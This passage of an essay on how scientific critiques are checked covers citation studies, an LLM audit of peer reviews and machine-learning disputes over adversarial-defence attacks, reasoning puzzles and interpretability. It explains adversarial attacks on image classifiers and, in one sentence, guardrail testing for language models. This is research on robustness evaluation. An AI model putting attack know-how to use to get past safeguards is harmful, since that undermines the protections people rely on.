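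Citation totals can also hide a change in what authors write about a paper. Pesquisa FAPESP's *The slow path to self-correction in science* describes a study of four influential psychology papers that new experiments had contradicted. Researchers kept citing the papers at a similar rate, and most ignored the contradiction, but positive citations fell slightly and negative ones rose slightly.

Some researchers who cite a criticised paper may not know about the critique, especially if it is one of dozens of results in a large replication project's article. AER comments are easier to find because they appear in the same journal as the paper they criticise and have "comment" in their titles. Yet even in the AER and two sister journals known for careful literature reviews, only 41 of 205 references to the criticised papers came with a reference to the comment. The original authors almost certainly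 knew about the comments, but they cited their own criticised work in 190 later papers and mentioned the comment in only 22 of them.

Fame may explain part of the gap. The AER's critics were on average nine years past their doctorates, compared with 15 for the original authors, and had published far less in top journals. In the 15 disputes where the critics were ahead on at least one measure of prestige, comments received 22% as many citations as the originals, which is higher than 14% but still low.

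Not every critique deserves a citation, since some AER comments confirm most of the original paper or correct a side issue. Ankel-Peters and colleagues therefore read every comment and judged whether researchers should cite it. The pattern was the same when they left out the comments they thought nobody needed to cite. Their ratings were a matter of judgment and were closer to the critics' ratings than to the original authors'.

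Schaeffer and colleagues give one example from machine learning. In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. The critique has 2% as many citations as the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this example to show that small venues give critiques too little visibility, so the citation gap may be wider than average and can't be used to estimate how often critiques are cited across the field.

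### What citations reveal about checking

Researchers who publish a re-test of a critique will almost certainly cite it, so its citation count is a rough upper limit on the number of published re-tests. The average AER comment had 56 citations, most of which were probably not re-tests. Ankel-Peters and colleagues ran citations of the original papers through an automatic classifier, which labelled 94% as mere mentions and only about 5% as supporting or contradicting the paper. If researchers cite comments in the same way, about three of the 56 citations support or contradict the comment.

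Low citation counts don't rule out private checks. A doctoral student might run a critic's code, confirm that a method doesn't work and move to another topic without citing anyone. If many people did this, citations of the original paper should fall. Ankel-Peters and colleagues had enough data to compare citation trends before and after a comment for 40 AER papers, and only five had significantly falling citations afterwards. The trend did change significantly for 23 of the 40, however, so some readers may have lost interest without causing a decline. Researchers may quietly abandon failed methods more often in machine learning, where they can often switch to another method within days.

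A rarely cited critique may still have been checked thoroughly in public. Of the 56 AER comments, 37 drew a published reply from the original authors. Comments make up only 2–3% of the journal's recent papers, so few ordinary papers can have drawn one. By this measure, a critique published in the AER is far more likely to be publicly challenged than an ordinary paper is. But the papers under attack were challenged more often than the critiques, since each had by definition drawn at least one published comment, while a third of the comments drew no reply.

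These replies come from people defending their own work, and most don't concede the problem, but they can contain information that nobody else has. Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed authors on both sides and heard from 119 of the 209 they contacted. One original author complained that the critics had privately sent many different results, some of which supported the paper, but published only the most negative one. If so, outside readers couldn't have discovered this from the comment. One critic complained that the original authors had refused to share their data, so the critics couldn't begin to work through the errors until the data became public.

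Readers can't always tell from a reply whom to believe. Critics and original authors often disagreed about how much of the original contribution survived, and Ankel-Peters and colleagues, who were not involved, often found the disputes confusing. A re-test by somebody outside both teams would usually be more informative than a reply.

Some well-known rebuttals in machine learning have been re-tested. It is harder to say how common such re-tests are, but figures from economics suggest that they are very rare there. Wagner and colleagues put replications and refutations at less than 0.1% of publications. If replicators chose their targets at random, fewer than one publication in a million would be a replication of a replication. This is a rough guess from general rates, not a count. But replicators favour influential papers, which puts critiques at a disadvantage, since the average AER comment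 received seven citations a year and the average criticised paper received 74. A bitter public dispute might attract more replicators than a quiet one, though.

The lack of outside re-tests matters less when the original authors are paying attention. Critics who submit a comment to the AER can expect the original authors to referee it and probably to reply in print. This makes a critic's mistakes more likely to be exposed, so these critics have good reason to check their work.

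The citation records are also evidence against the worry that researchers believe refutations too readily. If they did, they would probably cite the critique or stop citing the original, and in economics and psychology most do neither. This is only indirect evidence about belief, because an author may cite a discredited paper for its data or method. But in these two fields, a sound critique seems more likely to be overlooked than a false refutation is to be widely accepted.

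### How often reviewers' criticisms are wrong

Re-testing a random sample of critiques would be the most direct way to find out how often critiques are wrong. An easier substitute is to compare the thousands of criticisms in peer reviews with the papers under review. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, using reviews from the two-committee NeurIPS experiment of 2021.

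A language model, Grok 4.5, split the reviews into separate claims and checked them against 101 of the papers. To call a criticism wrong, the model had to quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper as evidence, and a program confirmed that the quotation appeared in the paper. One reviewer was surprised that a paper didn't mention an earlier study, but the model found a sentence in the paper discussing it.

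Of 5,527 concrete criticisms, which could in principle be settled from the paper itself, the model classified 18.2% as wrong and 34.1% as right, and left the rest unclear. Across all 7,747 criticisms, including more subjective ones, it classified 15.0% as wrong.

These rates could be too high. The model read the final versions of the papers, but the reviewers read the original submissions. If a reviewer correctly complained that an experiment was missing and the authors then added it, the model would count the complaint as wrong. This could affect many cases, since 89% of the criticisms judged wrong were complaints that something was missing. The sample also contained only accepted papers. Rejected papers probably have more real faults, so criticisms of them may be right more often.

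The rates could also be too low, because the model had to find a quotation before it could reject a criticism. Liu and colleagues can't tell which error is larger. They tested the model on 50 artificial cases, each made by copying a sentence from a paper and turning it into a complaint that the paper lacked that content. The model got 48 right, but real disagreements are usually less clear-cut.

Even an accurate error rate for review comments wouldn't be an error rate for critique papers. A reviewer may raise a dozen points in an afternoon, anonymously and without running any code, and will lose little if one of them is mistaken. A critique paper usually makes one central claim, is signed, and may have taken months of work. That should make critique papers more reliable, but their claims can also be harder to check. The model could confirm that a paper lacked something but not that a proof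 step failed or that a number in a table was wrong, so the study is least informative about the criticisms that most resemble refutations.

Area chairs read a paper's reviews and write a note explaining the decision, and these notes give some evidence of whether others catch mistaken criticisms. Liu and colleagues found that only 5.7% of the issues raised by a single reviewer reached the note, compared with 56.5% of those raised by three or more. Area chairs kept about 5% of the single-reviewer issues judged right and about 5% of those judged wrong. When two committees reviewed the same paper, the criticisms both made were no more likely to be right than those only one made.

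These results suggest that area chairs may go by how many reviewers make a criticism without checking whether it is right, but the use of final papers could also explain them. Authors are most likely to fix a problem when several reviewers or the area chair point it out, and once they fix it, the model counts the criticism as wrong. Correct criticisms that many reviewers shared could therefore be counted as shared mistakes.

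Reviewers seldom notice the same faults. Liu and colleagues estimate that a committee of three or four raises about 18% of the issues that a much larger pool of similar reviewers would eventually raise. If reviewers are no more thorough with critiques than with other papers, a committee can easily miss an error in a critique without favouring critiques.

Reviewers may now be agreeing more often, though not necessarily because they read more carefully. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used language models to measure how many of the problems listed in the shorter of two reviews of the same paper also appear in the other. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 reviews to 21.3% in 2027 reviews. It was higher when a detector flagged both reviews as written by a language model than when it flagged neither. Gusev didn't test whether the shared criticisms were correct. But if two reviewers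 rely on the same model, they may repeat the same mistaken objection to a critique, and an area chair who counts how many reviewers raise an objection would give it extra weight.

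## Case: an error in an attack on an image-classifier defence

A single dispute can show how an error gets into a critique and who finds it, which aggregate records rarely do. In late 2024, a team of experienced researchers reported breaking a defence for image classifiers. Within three weeks, one of the defence's inventors found a serious bug in the team's attack code.

### What a robustness claim says

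A *defence* is a method for making an image classifier resist adversarial examples, which here are photos altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice. A robustness claim includes a bound on how much the attacker may change the photo. For small colour photographs the usual bound is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each pixel's red, green and blue levels, stored as numbers from 0 to 255, by at most 8.

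For a single photo, the claim is that no permitted change will alter the classifier's answer. An altered photo that stays within the bound and gets a wrong answer is a checkable counterexample. No defence protects every photo, so researchers report *robust accuracy*, the share of test photos that the classifier still gets right under attack. To refute a claim of 48%, a critic has to make the classifier fail on more than 52% of the photos, including any it gets wrong without an attack.

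A reader can check such a critique without knowing how the critic found the altered photos. They can compare each photo with its original, confirm that no number changed by more than 8, and run the classifier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) relies on this to test whether language models can break published defences, and scores an attack only by the classifier's accuracy on the images the attack produces. The defence's claim is harder to check. Unless its developers have a mathematical proof, they can only report that the attacks they tried have failed, and somebody may later think of a better one.

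### The defence and the attack

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier that processes each photo at four resolutions at once, with random noise and jitter added, and combines the predictions of several of its own layers. For each class, it ranks the layers' scores and uses one from below the top, because averaging them would let one badly fooled layer decide the outcome. The idea comes from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

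Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny photos with 10 and 100 classes. When they also trained the classifier on attacked images, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, 5 and 9 points above the best earlier results. They measured these accuracies with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that researchers commonly run on new defences. They also presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop.

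Most strong attacks use the *gradient*, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. A defence can scramble the gradient without making the classifier any harder to fool. A standard attack then fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. This is called gradient masking, and critics look for it with an *adaptive attack* designed for the particular defence.

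On 22 November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that adaptive attacks cut the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The team included Nicholas Carlini, the critic of InstaHide, who by his own count had already broken more than 30 published defences. The team's starting figure of 62% for CIFAR-10 was 10 points below the one in the defence's original paper. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, says the team attacked a demonstration version from a public notebook, which was weaker than the original paper's main model. That may explain the lower starting figure.

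### The bug

The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. In each round the code limited the change to the permitted 8 steps per colour value, but it measured from the previous round's output instead of the original photo, so the changes could add up. When Fort re-ran the code, the largest change was 8 after one round, about 16 after two, 24 after three and 31 after four. Twenty rounds could take it to 160. The critics' correction says the attack exceeded the bound by a factor of 10, while Fort's note says up to 20. Both may be right, because the code permitted a factor of at most 20, and one altered photo that Fort printed had changed by 83, about ten times the bound.

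With a limit of 160, the test provides no evidence about the defence. Carlini himself had explained why six months earlier in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, a blog post about a different defence. An attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any picture into a plain grey square, and no classifier can tell what the square used to show. The critics' code could exceed half the range in its sixteenth round.

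Someone reading the code could easily have missed the mistake, because the code for a single round is correct and the error lies in how the rounds connect, but measuring the finished photos would have revealed it immediately. The usual argument for giving counterexamples less scrutiny depends on somebody checking them. Here the critics posted thousands of supposed counterexamples without noticing that many were invalid, though any reader with the files could have tested each one in a moment.

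Fort noticed the error because he tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the changes, and got different results. He then examined the critics' code, which was in a private repository, and found the cause. Jie Zhang, the first author of the critique, agreed with him by email on 10 December, 18 days after the report appeared. Two days later the senior author, Florian Tramèr, wrote publicly, "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." Fort published his note in January 2025, and the critics posted a corrected report in February.

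The critique had appeared as a preprint, so no reviewer had approved the faulty version. Conference reviewers might well have missed the bug too, since they don't have to open the code. Fort had a strong reason to look for it and access to files that most readers couldn't see. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this flawed refutation, and it supports their suggestion that original authors take part in reviewing critiques of their work.

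### What was left of the refutation

With the bound enforced, the attack still did most of the damage.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Critics' starting figure | After the faulty attack | After the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 62% | 4% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 48% | 1% | 14% |

The corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* also includes results from a second group, which had been evaluating the defence at the same time. Two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so the second group's results support the critique better than a repaired attack from the first team alone would have.

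The attack refutes nearly all of the defence's claim on CIFAR-10, where a program that always answered "cat" would score 10% under any attack. On CIFAR-100, always giving the same answer would score only 1%, so a defence that keeps 14% accuracy is of some use. The attack was first reported to have removed 98% of the robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the correct figure was 71%. That difference could reasonably have influenced a reader deciding whether the idea deserved more work.

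The result that the first report rejected was still overstated, although much of the evidence against it was invalid. Critiques contain errors more often than they reject sound results, and this dispute counts only towards the first rate.

Fort accepts that the defence has some weakness against attacks within the bound, but calls its remaining robustness "non-trivial". With a larger model than the critics used, he measured a robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. He describes this figure as preliminary. It comes from his own attack on his own defence, and a better attack could only lower it.

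He also questions whether all the successful attacks should count. In a November 2024 lecture, he showed the audience two altered photos, one of a house that the classifier now called a road and one of a sea that it called a mountain. Most people agreed with the classifier when given a short list of classes to choose from. If a permitted change makes a house look like a road to people as well, the classifier hasn't made the kind of mistake that robustness tests are meant to find. This is a fair objection to the definition, but two photos can't show how much it matters. Fort would need to show people a random sample of the successful attacks, with all 100 classes available, and count how often they were fooled too.

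### How well was the attacked result checked?

Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) attacks Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of an input before classifying it. Sabre had passed peer review at IEEE S&P 2024, one of the top computer security conferences, with a worse bug than the one in Carlini's critique.

Some of the figures in the Sabre paper were impossible. According to Carlini's blog post, the paper reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could move each pixel by half its range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image into the same grey square, which limits any classifier to 10% accuracy. The paper also reported that Sabre was more accurate under attack than without one. On one set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from about 84% to 95%. A reviewer could have questioned both results without reading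 the code.

The cause was a line in the evaluation code that replaced Sabre's real gradient with a crude estimate, which misdirected the attacks. When Carlini changed that line, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. On the digits it fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he increased the attack from 7 steps to 100.

Sabre's authors acknowledged that the attack worked, then released three more versions of the code, some with components their paper had not described. Carlini attacked each one by changing a single line. On the digits, his second attack fooled the classifier only 21% of the time. The version it targeted turned every pixel black or white, and he pointed out that earlier researchers had got better protection from this step alone, with attackers succeeding 13% of the time. Sabre's authors also objected that they had never set out to resist attacks designed specifically for Sabre.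 Carlini printed their response in full, though preprints are not required to include one.

This account is Carlini's, and it shows that an unreviewed critique can be more reliable than the reviewed paper it attacks. He presumably chose Sabre because its numbers looked wrong, so the case doesn't show how often reviewers miss such errors.

Each bug also favoured the team that made it. Sabre's bug made the attacks too weak, so the defence looked stronger, while the bug in Zhang's code made the attack too strong, which supported the critique. Each team could have missed its bug without being dishonest, because it had less reason to look for mistakes in a result that favoured it.

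### Checking the saved images

Before his last exchange with Sabre's authors ended, Carlini sent them a set of altered images so that they could test his fourth attack. He writes that they were unwilling to run the test, despite several requests. If a critic publishes such images, others can test the attack without the original authors' cooperation.

Zhang and colleagues recommended something similar after their own mistake. The critic saves the altered images to a file, and a separate script loads them, measures how far each one differs from its original, and runs the defence on them. The script can be a few lines long, and because it shares no code with the attack, a bug in the attack can't hide an invalid image. Reviewers could also ask for the file, so they wouldn't have to re-run the attack. If the defence adds random noise, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's does, the script should classify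 each image several times, since the answer may vary.

Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the size of the change is part of the result. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that researchers still commonly test defences with a fixed set of attacks at a single bound. It proposes using smallest-change attacks and plotting robust accuracy against the size of the change. A critic who drew this plot would have a good chance of noticing changes ten times too large.

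A separate script can confirm that a defence is broken, but not that it is robust, because it can't find the adversarial examples that a weak attack missed. Bugs that weaken attacks are a known problem. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports the same flaw in four of the most widely used attack libraries and calls for re-evaluating the defences tested with them. *AttackBench* (2024) identifies five programming errors in attack code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which covers 102 attack implementations, finds that the same attack performs quite differently across libraries. Errors like these mostly protect defences from criticism and seldom produce a false critique, because a critic whose attack fails usually has nothing to publish.

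Running the script also doesn't establish whether the critic attacked the right version of the defence or whether the test was fair. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a fairness problem in testing a guardrail, a defence that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. With the same attack, prompts and judge, the guardrail had a significant benefit in three of four comparisons or in none, depending on what text the evaluators let it read. Saved attacks would pass a script's checks whichever text the guardrail read.

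Documented corrections of published attacks are hard to find, even though Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Most of those attacks may have been sound, which is plausible given how easy they are to verify, or few people may have re-checked them. Researchers don't usually regard breaking one defence as a contribution, so a typical attack paper breaks around ten, and verifying it means getting ten sets of old code running. When Carlini and colleagues tried to run the code for 211 defence papers, spending up to a few hours on each, they succeeded with 46. Saved images would help even when the code doesn't run, because a reader can measure how far an image has changed without running the classifier.

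## Cases: refutations of reasoning and interpretability results that were re-tested

In the dispute over the image-classifier defence, both sides agreed on what counted as a successful attack, so a corrected run settled most of the argument. Researchers who disagree about whether language models can reason, or about what a network computes internally, often can't agree on what to measure. Even so, they have re-tested several prominent critiques, some within days, whereas economists hardly ever replicate a replication.

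### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple posted *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that these models' reasoning fails once a problem becomes complex enough. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

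The team analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. A program checked every move. Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less, although they were mostly well below the token limit. Even when the prompt spelled out a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size.

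### A joke with a valid objection

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, dated 10 June, and blamed the collapse on the design of the tests. On 13 June, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) called the reply "a detailed rebuttal". No journal or conference had reviewed either paper when it spread. The reply at first listed "C. Opus", meaning Anthropic's model Claude Opus, as an author (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Research*, 2025). Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, later removed the name because the preprint server doesn't accept AI authors. He thought Claude had done enough to be listed first.

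His best objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so the experiment marked models wrong for not solving them. In the larger puzzles, Apple's boat held three people, and a three-person boat can never get six or more pairs across. A short program can confirm this for six pairs by trying every legal crossing, since there are only 8,192 ways to place twelve people and a boat on two banks.

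The Apple team revised their paper to analyse only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. In their reply to critics, they cite a shift in "puzzle dynamics" but don't state that the larger puzzles were impossible. They also say their conclusion still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. They are right about this, since the impossibility of the larger puzzles can't explain failures on solvable ones.

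Lawsen's objection about length held up less well. In the first version of his reply, he considered the possibility that a model must rewrite its whole list of moves at every step. If so, a 64,000-token limit would stop it at six or seven disks, close to where Apple's scores fell. An early abstract, titled *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, therefore claimed that the tests "systematically exceed" the limits at the sizes where models failed. Readers pointed out that on large puzzles, models skip this rewriting and go straight to the final list. In the revised reply, Lawsen assumes a single list, at about ten tokens per move.

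| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the final list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

By this arithmetic, a full list for 13 or more disks doesn't fit, and the Apple team have since dropped every puzzle above 12. But scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list takes up only a few per cent of the limit. In his revised abstract, Lawsen writes only that the tests "risk exceeding" the limits. He now suggests that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that said it would stop to keep the answer short, but a single quotation doesn't show how often this happens. The Apple team report that on eight disks the first failure came at around move 40 of 255. If these failures were illegal moves,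 stopping early can't explain them, because it leaves moves out but doesn't make the listed moves wrong.

An accumulation of small mistakes better explains part of the drop. A model that gets 99.3% of its moves right would complete about 80% of five-disk puzzles, 17% of eight-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles, so a steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% at eight disks (probably 4 of 22 attempts, since the team discarded badly formatted answers) and collapsed at nine. The Apple team tried to rule out one version of this explanation by removing the randomness from R1's choice of words. The collapse remained, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. The explanation doesn't fit River Crossing, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves, too soon for small errors to have added up.

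Lawsen also changed the task by asking several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" but doesn't say how many trials he ran, and concedes that he couldn't afford enough for solid statistics. Apple was testing whether a model can carry out the steps of the solution. The new task doesn't test this, because programs for the puzzle appear in many textbooks, and a model might write one from memory and still be unable to carry out the steps itself.

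One of Lawsen's objections remains unanswered. The prompt for the block puzzle asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length, although by Lawsen's account the checking program accepted longer ones too. The Apple team doesn't mention this objection in its list of replies to critics.

The reply also had more obvious errors. The text of the first version gave five tokens per move, but its formulas used ten. The revised reference list still gives the Apple paper the catalogue number of the paper that introduced DeepSeek-R1. According to Lawsen, the mistaken assumption about rewriting the list came from someone who read a draft before publication, so in this case an informal review introduced an error.

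The Decoder reports that Lawsen called his paper a joke filled with errors. On 16 June, Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quoted a post in which Lawsen recalled hearing from a researcher who regularly had to review conference submissions of about the same quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," Lawsen wrote. His revised version still defends the paper's main conclusion, and the River Crossing objection is correct regardless of his intent. People who shared the reply without checking it spread one sound objection and one that soon had to be narrowed.

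### What other groups found

In the same month, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, praised the rigour of Apple's study in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* but also blamed the experimental set-up for the collapse. On 21 June, Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) quoted the abstract of a paper, written within 11 days of Lawsen's reply, that examined both the reply and Apple's study. According to the abstract, Lawsen had found flaws serious enough to invalidate Apple's most severe claims, but his own evidence might oversimplify the issue.

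In July 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reported new experiments in which models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs but did significantly worse on the Tower of Hanoi. River Crossing puzzles that large are easy, because they have a solution only if the boat holds at least four people, and then one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, a pair at a time. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but the method is the same throughout. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, since even six pairs can't cross if the boat holds only three people. The Tower of Hanoi result supports Apple's side, because another team also found that models struggled to carry out a long, simple procedure.

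The objection that some puzzles were impossible held up, but the objection about output length applied only to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The claim that the models' reasoning was intact remained unproven. Apple's finding survived only as a description of how models from early 2025 performed on puzzles of moderate size.

### GSM-Symbolic and the role of chance

Some of the same Apple researchers had published another sceptical result in October 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates whose names and numbers they could change. A model that understands a problem should do equally well on every version. They reported that accuracy varied between versions, tended to fall when the numbers changed, and fell much further when they added a remark irrelevant to the answer.

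By early November, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) had re-analysed the Apple paper in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*. They used it as a worked example of their argument that studies of language models often lack the statistics to support their conclusions. The main problem is that scores vary by chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and each version of the test contains 100 questions, its score will fall between about 72 and 88 on most versions, even though its ability never changes. A reader who sees 84 on the original questions and 76 on the new ones can't conclude that the new numbers confused the model.

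This calculation itself assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. Suppose the model always gets 75 of the templates right, always gets 15 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 10. It still averages 80, but its scores will mostly stay between 77 and 83, and a drop to 76 would be unlikely to happen by chance. A critic who uses the simpler calculation may therefore dismiss a real effect as noise. Later significance tests found real changes in some models but not others, which weakens the original claim about language models in general but doesn't refute it.

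Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* was a poster at ICLR in 2025, and ICLR's blog-post collection includes a later version of the critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. By then the critique had become mainly a tutorial on statistics, with *GSM-Symbolic* as a case study. Presenting a refutation as a lesson in method may make it easier to publish, but it may also make the refutation harder to notice for readers searching for objections to the original result.

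The test with irrelevant remarks went longer without a re-test. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated it on frontier models from 2026. Its author had seen people share the 2024 results "triumphantly" as if they still applied, and knew of no follow-up showing otherwise. The effect of the remarks shrank drastically after the author removed questions in which the added remark might affect the answer. One such question might ask what ten notebooks cost and add that two of them are damaged. A model could reasonably assume that the damaged ones should be left out.

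However, the replicator has discretion over which remarks count as ambiguous. Someone who has already seen which questions the models get wrong could unintentionally find more ambiguity in those. People who haven't seen the models' answers should make the selection, but the post has had no formal review in which reviewers would ask for this.

Both Apple papers tested models that are now old, so their scores aren't evidence of what current models can do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that reasoning models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after the Apple paper on puzzles. The debate is now about whether models reach their correct answers by sound steps, which medals and puzzle scores can't settle.

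### An illusion in activation patching

*Interpretability* research tries to explain what a network computes by examining its internals. One basic tool is *activation patching*, in which a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output changes to match the first. If it does, those numbers seem to carry the relevant information. Networks often spread a piece of information over many units, so in *subspace patching* the researcher copies only a particular combination of the numbers.

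In November 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that subspace patching can produce an "interpretability illusion". This can happen in a tiny network that repeats its input and has three internal units, A, B and C. Units A and C hold the input, while B always holds zero. The output is 2B + C, so A doesn't affect it. When the input is 1, units A, B and C hold 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. When the input is 5, they hold 5, 0 and 5, and the output is 5.

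Patching an equal mix of A and B from the run on 5 into the run on 1 raises the total A + B from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each unit. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output only through B, because the output ignores A. B never changes in normal use, so the network doesn't use this route, even though the result makes it look as if the network keeps its input in this mix of A and B.

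This example can be checked by hand, so nobody had to repeat an experiment to confirm that the effect is possible. It was still unclear what the effect meant for real networks. Distributed Alignment Search is a method that searches for such mixes automatically, so it was a main target of the warning. In January 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and several colleagues, some of whom had developed the method, published a reply arguing that the structure it finds is real.

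Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist in that group, reconsidered the dispute in 2026 in *Methodological disaster zone*, the annotated lyrics of a comic song about interpretability. He still thinks the structure is mathematically real, but he grants that a route no input could open may not be relevant to explaining the network. He calls the question of its relevance a difficult philosophical one, and compares having such a route to being able to sing beautiful arias only under impossible cosmic circumstances.

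The worry became more serious with a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues, cited by Potts, that very powerful non-linear methods can find arbitrary structure in a network. Potts says his own group usually guards against this by comparing results with those from random networks and testing whether the structure carries over to new cases. In his experience, the structure found in random networks doesn't carry over. But a researcher who has trained the method on every relevant example can't run the second test, because there are no new cases left.

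The critique's example held up, and critics and defenders still disagree about how often it matters in practice. Within about two months, some of the people best able to find a mistake in it had examined it closely. They had a method to defend, but it is hard to see how that bias could have hidden an error in such simple algebra.

### A test for saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (NeurIPS 2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output end, and drawing the maps again. A map that hardly changes can't contain much information about what the network learned, and some widely used methods produced such maps.

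Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld (2021) later argued that the test itself can mislead. They suspected that the choice of images explained some of the failures. If every picture shows a bright digit on a black background, for example, a map will tend to highlight the digit whether the network is trained or random, because there is nothing else to highlight. They built simple tasks to examine this and found that some of the original conclusions might reflect the tasks originally used more than the methods.

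Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) found that a method can pass the test without being useful, and that a useful method can do poorly. Maps made of noise could score well because noise changes completely each time. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, so even a good map should keep some of its shape, which lowers its score.

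These objections appeared three and five years after the critique, which had become a standard test in the meantime. They narrowed what can be concluded from a failure but did not overturn the central idea that an explanation of a trained network ought to depend on its training. The critique's assumptions were not unusual. Its weakness was in the comparison with a random network, which most readers would have considered the safe part of the experiment.

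### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept, such as baseball. They can then try to *steer* the model, for example by turning up the baseball feature to see whether the model starts to write about baseball.

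*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) reported that SAEs were bad at this. It tested steering and detection of concepts at two depths in each of two Google Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per test. For steering, another language model scored each text 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it read fluently. The three scores were combined with a harmonic mean, so a text with 2, 2 and 1 got 1.5, and a text with any zero got zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further), and SAEs weren't competitive.

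A partial rebuttal appeared after 16 months. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) first steered with 100 random SAE features and their official labels, and got scores largely consistent with AxBench. A bug or a difference in software is therefore unlikely to explain the results that follow.

Jørgensen and Hansen then changed how the features were labelled. The labels usually come from a language model, and a wrong label makes a good feature look useless. They instead used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts by topic. A feature that is active across posts tagged "baseball" and inactive in other posts gets the label "baseball". With features chosen and labelled this way, SAEs came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

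The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which had used a different set of concepts. For each Stack Exchange site, they discarded rare tags and features that had little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, and they suggest this may be because the new labels are simpler. LoRA might also have scored higher if they had run it on the new concepts.

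They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, and state that AxBench used one value for all of them. But AxBench describes trying several strengths for each concept and picking the one that did best on half of the instructions, which could mean that it also tuned each concept separately. If so, separate tuning explains less of the improvement.

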